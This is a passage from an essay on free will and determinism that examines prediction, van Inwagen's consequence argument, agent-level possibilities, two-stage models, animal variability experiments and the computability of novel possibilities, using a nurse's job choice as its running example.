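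A defender of van Inwagen could answer that you manage this only by putting the lock out of your mind. That may be true of many people, but it shows only that the belief is hard to keep in mind, and van Inwagen needed to show a contradiction. Pereboom, who proposed the weaker conditions, is himself a sceptic about free will. He holds that determinism would leave us able to deliberate rationally but would make us unfree in the sense required for blame.

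### Predicting one's own choice

The first of these conditions excludes certainty about what one will do. Isaac Levi went further. He thought that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, meaning that a person deciding between options cannot assign any probability to her choosing one of them.

One of Levi's reasons concerns an agent who is sure she will choose rationally. Suppose the nurse is certain that she will choose the better job, and works out that the nearby one is better. She must then give taking the city job a probability of zero. But if she is certain she won't take it, it is no longer one of her options, and the advice to choose the better option doesn't rule anything out. Levi concluded that she can keep both jobs as options only if she doesn't predict which she will choose.

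Another reason comes from using bets to measure probabilities. If the nurse thinks it 70 per cent likely that she will take the nearby job, she should apparently be willing to pay up to £70 for a ticket that pays £100 if she takes it. But she decides whether the ticket pays, so if she finds the jobs almost equally attractive, she might buy the ticket for £90 and take the nearby job to collect the money. The price she pays would then be a poor measure of how likely she had thought she was to take that job.

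Alan Hájek opposed Levi in a 2016 paper, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He thought the trouble with the ticket came from using bets to measure probabilities. Similarly, a thermometer that warms the water gives a bad reading, but the water had a temperature before anyone put the thermometer in. Hájek's view also fits better with how people treat evidence about themselves. If the nurse has stayed near her mother every time she has changed jobs, her colleagues will think it likely that she will stay again. It would be strange if she alone could not draw that conclusion.

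Levi was right about a related point. The nurse can think "I will probably take the nearby job", but it would be odd for her to treat this as a reason to take it. Her forecast already depends on what she expects her reasons to favour, so using it as a further reason would count those reasons twice. On either view, determinism does not threaten her deliberation. Pereboom's condition requires only that she not be certain what she will do, and if Levi is right, she has no forecast for determinism to undermine.

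### Predictions offered to the chooser

Other people might be able to predict the nurse's choice better than she can. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, imagined a scientist who knows everything about a person's brain and calculates what she is about to choose. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) argues that even if her brain were a perfect mechanism, the scientist would still not know the truth about her decision before she made it.

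MacKay's argument depends on what would happen if she believed the prediction. If the scientist describes her breathing, reading the description may excite her and change how she breathes, but he can allow for that in advance. He cannot allow for the effect on the part of her brain that is about to take in the description, because he would have to describe that part as it will be once she believes him, and it is not yet in that state. If she believed him, his description would therefore become out of date. MacKay thinks that the truth is what anyone would be right to believe, and she would be wrong to believe this description. He thinks she would be right to believe that she has a decision to make and that unless she makes it, nobody will.

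MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, tests whether an action is voluntary by asking whether you could still change it after being told it was coming. A sneeze is involuntary at a late enough stage because you could do nothing about it even if someone warned you. But if someone tells you that you are about to choose porridge over prunes, you can still change your mind. A scientist who adjusted the prediction for the effect of telling you would then have to adjust for the effect of telling you the new prediction, and so on without end. MacKay admits that the scientist might still predict your choice correctly if he didn't tell you the prediction.

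The argument is less general than it looks. The table shows how three nurses with different temperaments would respond to a prediction.

| Prediction she hears | Contrary nurse | Suggestible nurse | Settled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will take the nearby job" | Takes the city job | Takes the nearby job | Takes the nearby job |
| "You will take the city job" | Takes the nearby job | Takes the city job | Takes the nearby job |

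According to MacKay's test, as The Grice Club (2011), a philosophy blog, states it, a person is free if there is no prediction that she would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve. The contrary nurse passes because no prediction she hears can come true. The suggestible nurse makes either prediction true by believing it, but she also passes because she would not have been mistaken to doubt it, since her doubt might have led her to do something else.

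The settled nurse is the difficult case. She loves her mother, has made up her mind, and will take the nearby job whatever anyone tells her. The first prediction is true whether she believes it or not, so she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. Reading it changes her brain, so a full description of her brain would still go out of date, but the prediction about her job would not. MacKay could say that she has the power to defy it and simply doesn't want to. That is plausible, but his argument then depends on her having this power, when he wanted it to depend on logic, and we need to know what having that power amounts to in a deterministic world.

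P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans raised a different objection in 1970. It is easy to build a machine that behaves like the contrary nurse. A computer can print 1 whenever it receives 0, and 0 whenever it receives 1. If we have to tell it in advance what it will print, we will always be wrong, yet nobody thinks the computer is free. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) traces the puzzle to the fact that such a prediction is itself an event in the world it is about. An observer outside a deterministic universe could predict everything in it, including each failed prediction, but a predictor inside cannot always do so, however fast it calculates.

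MacKay had already faced a version of this objection when a Major Hume asked, after his lecture, whether the same situation could be set up in a computer program. He agreed that the logic would be the same, but said that a computer handles only the symbols of beliefs, so the question of what it would be right to believe doesn't arise. This reply makes the argument depend on the difference between a believer and a machine that responds to symbols. That difference, if it exists, may well matter to choice, but it doesn't come from being hard to predict. The argument still shows that telling the nurse what she will do doesn't make the decision for her, because she has to decide what to make of the prediction and may decide to ignore it.

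### Open to the agent, fixed by the physics

List defends a stronger claim than Dennett or MacKay. He agrees with libertarians that free choice requires more than one real possibility, but argues that a deterministic physical world can contain such possibilities. His position, which he calls "compatibilist libertarianism" in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, depends on a distinction between levels of description.

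Suppose that *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are two complete physical states that the nurse and her surroundings might be in on Monday. They differ in what a few neurons are doing. In both, she has the same beliefs and desires and has not decided between the jobs, so a psychologist would describe both as a single state, *A*. The physics is deterministic, so each physical state leads to only one outcome.

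| Physical state on Monday | Agent state on Monday | Agent state on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| *a*<sub>1</sub> | *A* | *B*: she has taken the nearby job |
| *a*<sub>2</sub> | *A* | *C*: she has taken the city job |

Let *T*(*s*) be the physical state that follows *s*, and let σ(*s*) be the agent state that *s* realises. The agent states that can follow *A* are then

{σ(*T*(*s*)) : σ(*s*) = *A*} = {*B*, *C*}

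*T* gives exactly one result for each physical state, so the physics is deterministic. But the set has two members, *B* and *C*, so the agent state *A* does not determine what comes next. In List's terms, both are agent-level possibilities.

Physics can also be indeterministic while only one course is open to the agent. Suppose chance governed the nurse's neurons, but she took the nearby job in every physical outcome of every state that realises *A*. The set would then contain only *B*. Chance in the physics is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for openness at the level of the agent.

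A critic will say that the nurse is in *A* only by being in some more specific physical state. If on Monday that state is *a*<sub>1</sub>, and *a*<sub>1</sub> leads to *B*, then her physical state has already settled the matter. On this view, saying that *A* leaves the city job open means only that someone who cannot see her neurons cannot rule it out.

List replies first that the critic has only repeated the model's own assumption that the physics is deterministic. Whether a system is deterministic at the level of agents depends on what agent states fix, so a fact about *a*<sub>1</sub> is no objection. Second, he argues that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, as long as it fits with the rest of science. Unemployment, for example, is real even though it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by describing their options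 and why they took one of them, so List thinks we should accept that the options are real too. Finally, he and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could coherently have an endless series of lower levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic. Such a world would have no bottom level to settle whether it was "really" deterministic.

List's first reply is correct but does little to support his case, since the critic can accept every line of the table. The critic doubts that {*B*, *C*} describes what *this* nurse could have done, as opposed to what people in her state of mind do. The endless levels are hypothetical, as List says himself, and won't help if our world has a bottom level. His case therefore depends mostly on what explanation requires.

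Cory Clark, the psychologist in the debate with List and Caruso, denies that explanation requires open alternatives. To explain why someone chose tea over coffee, we look at her genes, her upbringing, the price and the time of day. Clark argues that adding that she might have chosen coffee with all of these the same explains nothing more. List can answer that the question "why tea rather than coffee?" makes sense only if coffee was available. But coffee may count as available if she would have chosen it had tea cost more. This is possibility in Dennett's broad sense, and it requires no branching at any level.

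The model also shows that branching is not enough for choice. The description "someone tossed the coin" leaves both heads and tails open, although the physics of the toss may fix the result, but the coin doesn't choose. List agrees, and treats chance and the availability of options as different kinds of openness. The nurse chooses the nearby job responsibly if she intentionally endorses it, her intention makes the difference to which job she takes, and she could have taken the other job, though perhaps without endorsing it as much.

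Caruso poses a dilemma for him. If the nurse's reasons do not determine which job she takes, her choice is a matter of luck. If they do, only one job can follow from her state of mind, and the agent level is deterministic after all. The table illustrates the first possibility. Nothing in *A* distinguishes the nurse who takes the nearby job from the nurse who takes the city job, because both have the same beliefs and desires. They differ only in a few neurons, which is not a reason for taking one job over the other.

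List answers the second half by arguing that a reason can single out one option without removing the others. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order wine at a restaurant, but he still could. In the model, however, wine is a possibility only if at least one physical state that realises his state of mind leads him to order it. Such a state probably exists, since brains can vary in so many ways, but it would make him order wine against his own preference, which is a strange thing for freedom to depend on. In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) makes the related criticism that an open possibility does not by itself give someone the ability to choose it. Since List holds that a free agent takes the most rational course, MacBride also suspects him of "a kind of psychological fatalism". List concedes that a successful deterministic psychology would refute free will as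 he understands it.

### Selecting, and having something to select from

The compatibilist case explains an agent's choice by her reasons and shows that those reasons can make the difference even if the past fixed them. It adds little about how she weighs them, which a theory of practical reasoning still has to explain. When her reasons are evenly balanced, neither Dennett's broad possibilities nor List's open ones explain why she chooses one job over another.

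It has even less to offer on new options. Kapitan and Pereboom describe what someone must believe about the actions she is deliberating between, so they assume that she already has them in mind. List comes closer, because he distinguishes the options that are really available to an agent from her "consideration set", the options she pays particular attention to. Suppose that a third physical state, *a*<sub>3</sub>, also realises *A* on Monday and leads to *D*, in which she has proposed a shared post. In that case, *D* was possible for her as an agent on Monday, although she did not think of it until later in the week. But the model does not explain what brought *D* into her consideration set. It can also represent *D* only if someone has included it among the agent states, and a psychologist who listed only the two jobs and refusing both would have left it out.

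MacKay thought that if some events in the brain lack physical causes, they would contribute nothing to the freedom we feel in choosing. Their effects would appear in imagination, as "a new and unbidden idea", or in which of the many relevant facts caught our attention. He did not claim that all originality comes from such events, and a deterministic brain could also produce unexpected ideas. The nurse might have thought of a shared post because a neuron fired by chance, or because she had overheard a colleague complaining about part-time contracts.

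## The case that choice requires an open future

Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free choice. They can accept almost everything compatibilists say about how the nurse's reasons led to her letter. But they think that if the past and the laws of nature determined before she was born that she would write it, it was never up to her whether to write it.

### The consequence argument

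Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this view in *An Essay on Free Will*. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before our birth. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

His formal version uses the letter N. As Uzquiano, in *The Consequence Argument*, explains, N*p* means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Two rules govern it:

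- *Alpha:* nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
- *Beta:* if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about whether *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the complete state of the world at some time before there were people, *L* the laws of nature, and *P* the truth that the nurse writes to both hospitals. The sign □ means "necessarily". The website The Information Philosopher sets out van Inwagen's opening steps, and the rest follow from the two rules:

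1. □((*P*<sub>0</sub> & *L*) → *P*). This is what determinism implies.
2. □(*P*<sub>0</sub> → (*L* → *P*)). This rearranges step 1.
3. N(*P*<sub>0</sub> → (*L* → *P*)). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. N*P*<sub>0</sub>. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(*L* → *P*). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N*P*. By Beta again, nobody has a choice about whether the nurse writes.

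Many compatibilists reject Beta, which steps 5 and 7 rely on. In their view, the nurse had a choice about the letter because she would not have written it if she had decided not to. She had no choice about the laws of nature or the past, because they would have been the same whatever she decided. They conclude that Beta is invalid. Incompatibilists answer that this test for having a choice is too weak. A woman in a coma might get up if she decided to, but she has no choice about staying in bed because she cannot decide.

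Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta that does not depend on determinism. A fair coin lies on a table and nobody tosses it. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody has a choice about its landing neither way, which is false because anyone in the room could have tossed it.

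*How to Make Beta Better* reports that van Inwagen revised his interpretation of N in response. Roughly, N*p* now means that *p* is true and would still have been true if anyone had done anything else they were able to do. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. On this reading, compatibilists can accept Beta and reject a premise. David Lewis rejected step 6. He thought that the nurse could have kept silent, and that if she had, some small event just beforehand would have violated the actual laws. She would not have caused the violation, so she would not need the power to break laws.

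Many people find Lewis's answer hard to believe, but it is consistent, so the argument does not refute compatibilism. It does require compatibilists to accept either a modest notion of having a choice or the claim that the past or the laws would have been slightly different if we had acted differently. Bajić warns that the debate will make little progress if philosophers read the conditions on a counterexample to Beta too strongly.

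### The agent as a cause

If the consequence argument is sound and people choose freely, determinism is false. But a gap in the chain of causes would not by itself give the nurse control over what she does. Richard Taylor, who argued against cybernetics in 1950 and explained purpose by desire and belief, later proposed that the agent, in this case the nurse, causes the action herself.

In *Action and Purpose* (1966), Taylor argued that when a man raises his arm, the man causes it to rise, and that this can't be reduced to a desire or some other event inside him causing it. He also no longer thought that explaining behaviour by its purpose gave its causes. In his textbook *Metaphysics* he added that an action is free only if the agent causes it and no earlier conditions were sufficient for it. In his view, an agent may act for a reason, but the reason cannot be the cause. Davidson had argued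 in 1963 that reasons can be causes.

Philosophers call this view agent causation, and Taylor himself admitted that it was strange. It restores the person's role in explaining action, as Hornsby also wanted to do, but it makes the timing of actions hard to explain, a difficulty C. D. Broad had raised in the 1930s. The nurse existed all week, so if she alone caused the letter, why did she write it that evening and not on Monday? The natural answer is that she had just thought of a shared post, but having that thought is an event. If the event helped cause the letter, she was not the whole cause, and if it did not, its occurrence just before she wrote looks like a coincidence.

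### Choices that form a character

Robert Kane tried to defend libertarianism without positing a special kind of cause. He thought most free acts could follow inevitably from a person's character, as Luther's refusal to recant perhaps did. But he required the person to have helped form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which he called self-forming actions.

In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She believes she ought to stop and help, but she also wants to go on for the sake of her career. Kane supposed that such a conflict stirs up brain activity that is sensitive to tiny undetermined events. She is making two efforts at once, one to help and one to get to her meeting, and each makes the other less certain to succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for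 a reason she accepts as her own.

Chance does not always remove responsibility. If a man slams his arm down on a glass table to break it, and it is a matter of chance whether the glass breaks, he is still to blame if it does. Kane accepted that someone making an undetermined choice cannot guarantee its outcome beforehand, but he denied that control requires this power. He compared a self-forming choice to an experiment with one's values. The nurse might take the city job as one sensible path for her life and accept responsibility for that choice, although nothing in her past required her to make it.

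But the man with the table was trying to do only one thing. If the nurse is trying to settle on both jobs, she is trying to make two decisions that she knows exclude each other, and few people would describe being torn that way. Kane's account also doesn't cover the shared post, because his chooser begins with two options and ends with one of them.

### Settling what happens

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues more broadly that determinism would rule out action of any kind, including much of what animals do. On her view, to act is to settle something, such as whether one's arm will go up, and nobody can settle a matter that is already settled. If the state of the world in 1900 had already settled whether the nurse would write, she could not settle it herself. The same would be true of a dog deciding which way to go round a tree.

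An open future does not require the agent's reasons to be closely balanced. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) describes Steward's example of a man considering whether to move in with his girlfriend when everything he wants and values favours it. He would gain nothing from a real chance of suddenly refusing against all his reasons, which Steward compares to a "mad irruption". He needs the power not to go ahead, and he can have that power without any risk that it will operate by itself.

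A compatibilist will say that "settle" has two meanings. In one sense, a matter is settled once earlier facts entail how it will turn out. In the other, whatever makes the difference settles it, as the last vote counted settles a tied election even if the voter made up her mind years earlier. The nurse could settle the matter in the second sense even in a deterministic world. Steward thinks this second sense does not capture what agents do, because a deterministic process would only pass through them. This will convince people who already share her view of action, but it gives others less reason to adopt it.

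### Choice as a beginning

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle made a stronger claim than any of these philosophers. He held that a choice introduces something into history that earlier facts did not contain. In *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961), he argued that real choice needs uncertainty within limits. Someone who knew every consequence of every act would only have to pick the best act. In a world without any order, no act would make any result more likely, so choosing would achieve nothing. The chooser compares outcomes that exist only in her imagination, and Shackle thought that imagination could create new ones.

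Shackle used this to criticise probability in theories of decision. If the nurse assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two outcomes and then thinks of a third, she has to lower the first two to give the third any probability. He proposed measuring how much each outcome would surprise her instead. She can judge that the third outcome, a shared post, would not surprise her at all without judging the other two any more surprising, so she never needs a complete list of outcomes.

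That is a good criticism of theories that begin with the list already made, but Shackle's larger claim does not follow from it. His argument from perfect knowledge shows that the nurse must not already know how everything will turn out. Determinism does not require that she or anyone else know this. She could be thoroughly uncertain even if only one future were possible.

Whether earlier facts "contain" a choice also depends on what "contain" means. Turning a kaleidoscope can produce a pattern that no one has ever seen or described, yet the position of the glass and the turn of the hand may fix every detail of it. Similarly, the shared post could be new to the nurse and everyone who had taught her, and impossible to state in the terms of the original offers, and still have sufficient causes. An idea is new in these senses relative to what someone had thought, supplied or described, so its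 novelty does not show that it lacked a cause.

People are often unaware of what prompted a thought, so although Shackle might point out that new ideas seem to come from nowhere, that experience doesn't show that they had no cause. The content of the idea is also evidence against him. The nurse thought of these two hospitals, three days with one and two with the other, and her mother's evenings. That fit would be a remarkable accident if earlier facts contributed nothing. If they supplied the materials and only the final step was new, Shackle's claim applies only to that step, and he offers little evidence that it had no sufficient cause.

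Even if he were right about that step, we would still need a reason to count it as the nurse's own. An idea that did not come from her memory, concerns or habits of thought would be hers only in the sense that it occurred in her head.

### Two identical nurses

If a free choice must be undetermined, two worlds could be alike in every detail until the moment of decision and then diverge. In each world, a nurse has the same mother, the same job offers and the same thoughts in the same order, but one nurse takes the nearby job and the other takes the city job. Nothing about the nurses before that moment explains why they chose differently, so the difference seems to be luck.

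Van Inwagen, although a libertarian, developed a version of this objection. In his example, Jane has good reasons for a holiday in Hawaii and for one in Colorado, and she chooses Hawaii. God then winds the universe back to a minute before her choice and lets it run again, thousands of times. Van Inwagen expected the proportion of Hawaii choices to settle towards some figure. He thought that after watching 726 replays, we would find it hard not to see the next result as a matter of chance.

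Kane and other libertarians reply that Jane acts for her own reasons in every replay, which is true and distinguishes her from someone having a muscle spasm. But Neil Levy objects that although her reasons explain why she is choosing between Hawaii and Colorado instead of, say, taking up yoga, they do not explain why she chose Hawaii *rather than* Colorado. Alfred Mele suggests a different reply, that her past choices helped shape her current odds of choosing each option. This gives her some responsibility for the odds, but the same question arises about those earlier choices if they too were undetermined.

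McCall and Lowe argue that the replays wrongly attach the indeterminism to the single act of choosing. They place it in the deliberation that leads up to the act, which McCall elsewhere calls a "controlled indeterministic process". Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell develop this reply in a co-written chapter. In their account, Jane works out how much weight to give swimming and hiking by imagining and comparing the two holidays, rather than starting with fixed weights, and the resulting weights explain why she prefers Hawaii. They also deny that the replays reveal any fixed probability, since any run of replays will produce *some* proportion, and that does not show that the proportion was there beforehand.

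But the objection requires only that the two nurses diverge, not that there be a fixed probability. If they now diverge on Tuesday, when one begins to give slightly more weight to her mother's health, nothing about them before Tuesday explains that difference. The reply therefore moves the luck to an earlier point without removing it, though it does establish that a choice can follow from a person's considered judgement even if chance affected how she reached it.

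Potter and Mitchell concede more than many libertarians would. They agree that once the nurse's deliberation has led her firmly towards one job, she cannot intentionally choose the other at that same instant, because changing her mind would take further thought and time. They do not regret that she lacks this power, since using it would mean acting against everything she had just concluded. But the concession makes their free agent look very like a compatibilist's at the moment of choice. Carstensen argues that, for agents who are not determined, we must either give up the idea of free will or accept some randomness as part of it.

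### Chance first, judgement second

In a two-stage model, chance affects what comes to mind, and the agent then uses judgement to select from it. Potter traces the idea to the psychologist William James in 1884. Dennett, though a compatibilist, worked out a version in his 1978 essay "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want". In it, a partly undetermined process in the mind produces considerations, and the agent dismisses many as irrelevant and reasons about the rest. For example, an academic choosing between two job offers might decide on the basis of six considerations, when a seventh that happened not to occur to her would have changed her mind.

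Mele's version, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), likewise leaves undetermined only which beliefs come to mind while an agent deliberates. The agent's best judgement can then lead to a decision as reliably as it would in a deterministic world. Mele points out that we do not control everything that occurs to us even if determinism is true, so a little indeterminism at this stage takes away no control we would otherwise have. He presents this as the best option for a cautious libertarian but does not himself claim that free will requires it.

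This model comes closer than Kane's to explaining the shared post, because it allows the set of options to grow. Suppose the idea has a one-in-ten chance of occurring to the nurse on any evening, independently of the others, and that she will certainly act on it if it does. The chance that it occurs to her within *n* evenings is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

which is about 52 per cent for seven evenings and 77 per cent for fourteen. She cannot summon the idea, but by taking another week over the decision she can make it much more likely to come.

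She may have other ways to influence it. Potter and Mitchell describe how the chemical norepinephrine, released across the cortex when an animal's actions are not working, seems to move networks of neurons out of their usual patterns and widen the search for alternatives. Azadi, in *Naturalizing Free Will*, likewise describes organisms as using noise, for instance to escape a poor solution they would otherwise keep returning to. The random resetting in Ashby's homeostat served a similar purpose, but no judgement followed it.

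None of this requires real indeterminism. Deterministic computer programs routinely produce numbers with no pattern a user could detect. If such a program determined which ideas occurred to the nurse, and it produced the shared post on one evening in ten, the percentages would be the same. She would have the same variety to choose from and could predict her ideas no better. Dennett thought such a generator would serve us just as well.

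A libertarian can still insist that the process generating an agent's ideas be truly indeterministic. If it were deterministic, the past and the laws of nature would entail which idea came to her and what she did with it, so the consequence argument would still apply. Indeterminism at this first stage breaks that entailment. But if her judgement then follows inevitably from whatever has come to mind, the only part of the process that could have gone differently is the part she did not control. So unpredictability is enough to explain where her options come from, and real indeterminism matters to a separate argument about whether her future was open.

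The biologist Keith Farnsworth's *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017) gives a cybernetic account that requires both a non-zero probability of more than one option and an internal, non-random means of choosing between them. The agent must generate its options from a model of itself that can calculate the consequences of each. Yet Farnsworth's working definition requires only that the agent might act otherwise in *similar* circumstances if it had formed a different will. A deterministic system could meet that condition, since similar circumstances can have different results.

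### Flies, pigeons and people

Some biologists have looked for spontaneity in behaviour. Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2007. They tethered fruit flies in place, leaving them free to beat their wings and try to turn, and used a meter to record each fly's turning attempts. They surrounded some of the flies with a plain white screen. Since nothing in these flies' view changed, a simple input–output device in their position should have produced either steady behaviour or noise.

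The flies kept turning, and the timing of their turns did not fit simple random noise. Bursts of turns alternated with long pauses, a pattern resembling the search paths of some foraging animals. Further analysis suggested that the flies' brains behaved as a nonlinear system, in which small differences can grow. Maye and colleagues concluded that flies have mechanisms for starting behaviour without an outside cue.

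That is good evidence against the view that a fly only reacts. It is not evidence that the fly's turns are undetermined, because simple deterministic rules can produce the same kind of irregularity. Take the rule

*x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.300, the rule gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and so on, and never settles. Starting from 0.301, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but by the eighth step the two series are at 0.45 and 0.72. Someone who could measure the starting value to only two decimal places could not predict the later numbers, even though the rule fully determines them. The experiment counts against one simple kind of noise, but it cannot distinguish a deterministic system like this from one in which undetermined events produce the small differences.

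The psychologist Allen Neuringer showed that animals can learn to be variable. In experiments he published with Suzanne Page in 1985, pigeons completed a sequence by making eight pecks across two keys, which allows 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 sequences. In one condition, a pigeon got food only if its sequence differed from each of its last 50. The birds varied their pecking widely and earned many rewards. When they later received food just as often but no longer had to vary, their sequences became more repetitive. So their variability responded to its consequences, like any other learned behaviour, and was not just a failure to repeat sequences accurately.

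People can learn this too. When Neuringer asked students to type random sequences of two digits, their first attempts were noticeably nonrandom. With feedback on several statistical measures, they learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable on those measures from a computer's random numbers. But a program generated the computer's numbers, so a process can pass this test and still be determined. In a later experiment by Neuringer and Christopher Voss, people learned to approximate a series generated by a chaotic rule of the kind described above.

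The pigeons vary their behavior to get food, and the reward determines how much they vary but not which sequence they produce next. This gives the two-stage model some support, since it suggests that animals can vary their behavior more when variation is rewarded. Deciding whether the variability has a deterministic source would require evidence about the brain and, ultimately, about physics.

### Mitchell and his critics

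Mitchell has argued since 2023 that physics already favours the libertarian view of free will. In *Free Agents* (2023), he presents an evolutionary case that organisms act for purposes of their own and are not machines pushed about by physical forces. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Potter, Ellis and Mitchell add a case against determinism. Quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have an exact position and an exact momentum together, and they take this to be a fact about the particle, not about our instruments. They conclude that the present state of the world is slightly indefinite, and that this indefiniteness grows in chaotic systems, so the present does not fix the future even for large objects such as brains.

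Potter and colleagues contrast this with the usual libertarian picture, in which a brain runs deterministically until a quantum event changes its course. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart joked that such an event might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Potter and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they know of no evidence that mammals' decisions generally depend on a single neuron firing, let alone on one quantum event. They think indeterminacy is everywhere in the brain, where a large molecule in water undergoes about 10<sup>14</sup> collisions a second. Since so many futures are possible, they say we should ask where control comes from instead of where freedom comes from.

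The physics that Potter and colleagues rely on is more disputed than they acknowledge. Deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions as other interpretations, including those they cite as support. They have a stronger case when they say that nobody has shown determinism to be true and that philosophers should not take it for granted.

Potter and Mitchell explain control by saying that physics leaves some outcomes open, and that the organisation of a living thing can help settle them. They compare this to a computer, whose hardware and software constrain where its electrons go. But hardware would constrain electrons in a deterministic world too. Likewise, the nurse's beliefs could make the difference to what she does whether or not physics leaves anything open, as List's test for difference-making showed. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, an October 2025 commentary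 on their work, accepts that evolved agents have robust causal powers, but points out that on Potter and Mitchell's own account an organism has to *constrain* indeterminacy to gain control. It is then hard to see how the indeterminacy could make a choice more up to the agent.

Philip Goff raises the opposite objection in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* He imagines that physics gives a 90 per cent chance that he will water his dragon tree. He argues that if watering it is really up to him, physics can fix neither that probability nor the outcome. Mitchell can answer that no such probability exists before Goff deliberates. But if quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to everything a brain might do, it is not obvious how Mitchell could avoid accepting one.

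The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky accepts quantum indeterminacy in his book *Determined* (2023) but holds that our biology and history still leave us with no choice. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) replies that Sapolsky treats a person as a fixed procedure that turns inputs into acts. He compares this to replacing judges with a formula. Somebody has to judge, because no set of laws and precedents could state in advance how much every consideration should count in every case. The nurse also could not have known in advance how to weigh two hospitals, a frail mother and a mortgage, so she had to work out what mattered while she was deciding.

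That describes deliberation well and explains why she needed the week, but it does not show that the week could have ended differently. A chess program has no stored reply for most of the positions it meets, so it also has to calculate what matters in each one. Yet given the same position, settings and computing steps, a deterministic program produces the same move every time.

Mitchell adds that people shape the character they later act from. The nurse might have taught herself over the years to look for a third possibility whenever she felt trapped between two. If she did, her idea that evening came partly from her own earlier efforts. A compatibilist can say the same. Sapolsky will ask what led her to make those efforts, and Mitchell's answer requires that she had real alternatives then too.

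## The case that new possibilities cannot be computed

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and several colleagues argue that living things find possibilities that no set of rules contained in advance. A chess program, by contrast, can surprise its programmer but only makes moves allowed by the rules it started with. Their argument is about computation and does not require determinism to be false. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) state in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that an organism's agency does not rest mainly on randomness or on gaps in causation.

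In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) defines an algorithm as a series of exact steps, each of them a logical or mathematical operation, that dependably carries out a computation. Its steps can run in parallel and involve chance, and it doesn't have to end. The standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, which reads symbols from a tape and follows a table that determines what it writes and where it moves next.

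On this definition an algorithm can involve chance, and some deterministic processes are not algorithms. For example, if every possible computer program were numbered, a lamp could light on day *n* if program *n* would eventually stop, and stay dark otherwise. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A rule therefore fixes the lamp's state on every day, but no algorithm could produce the whole sequence. So even if physicists proved determinism, we would not know whether anyone could compute how the nurse came to think of a shared post.

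### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, start from the uses of ordinary objects. Someone in London today can use a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. She can also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Kauffman and Roli say that the number of uses is indefinite. It has no fixed value, nobody knows how to show that it is infinite, and new uses keep appearing. In 1265, for example, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection. The uses also have no natural order, and none can be deduced from the others. For example, you can't deduce that an engine block's corners will crack coconuts from the fact that the block makes a good paperweight.

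They think evolution works the same way. The swim bladder of fish probably evolved from a lung that had taken in water. Once it held both air and water, it could help a fish gauge its buoyancy, a function that nobody could have deduced from breathing. They conclude that neither set theory nor any mathematics built on sets, including numbers and probabilities, can apply to uses that emerge over time.

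The step to set theory is weak. One of its axioms states that two sets are identical if they have the same members, and Kauffman and Roli object that nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But under the axiom, two sets can be identical even if nobody can prove it. Nobody could prove Fermat's last theorem until the 1990s, but the set of exceptions to it was always empty. The members of a set don't need a natural order either, since we can count the nurses on a ward without ranking them. A better reason for doubt is that "use" is vague and depends on what people go on to invent, so nobody can say exactly what the set should contain. That supports the claim that some uses are new to any description we could give today.

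The process that finds a use could still be computable, even though no program could list everything a screwdriver is good for. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can list all the truths about whole numbers and nothing else, but a simple program can print 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever, and every line will be true. Similarly, a program might match "long, stiff and pointed" to what a fisherman needs and propose using the screwdriver as a spear. The nurse, too, needed to find only one new arrangement.

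Kauffman and Roli also stress how little of what is possible will ever exist. There are about 10<sup>260</sup> possible proteins 200 amino acids long. If each of the universe's 10<sup>80</sup> particles had made one every 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds since the universe began 10<sup>17</sup> seconds ago, they would have made 10<sup>140</sup>. Making them all would therefore take about 10<sup>120</sup> times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli give 10<sup>37</sup>, but their own figures imply the larger number.) So nothing could find a useful protein by trying them all. But a one-line rule describes every possible protein of this length, so this is a different difficulty from the one in the screwdriver example.

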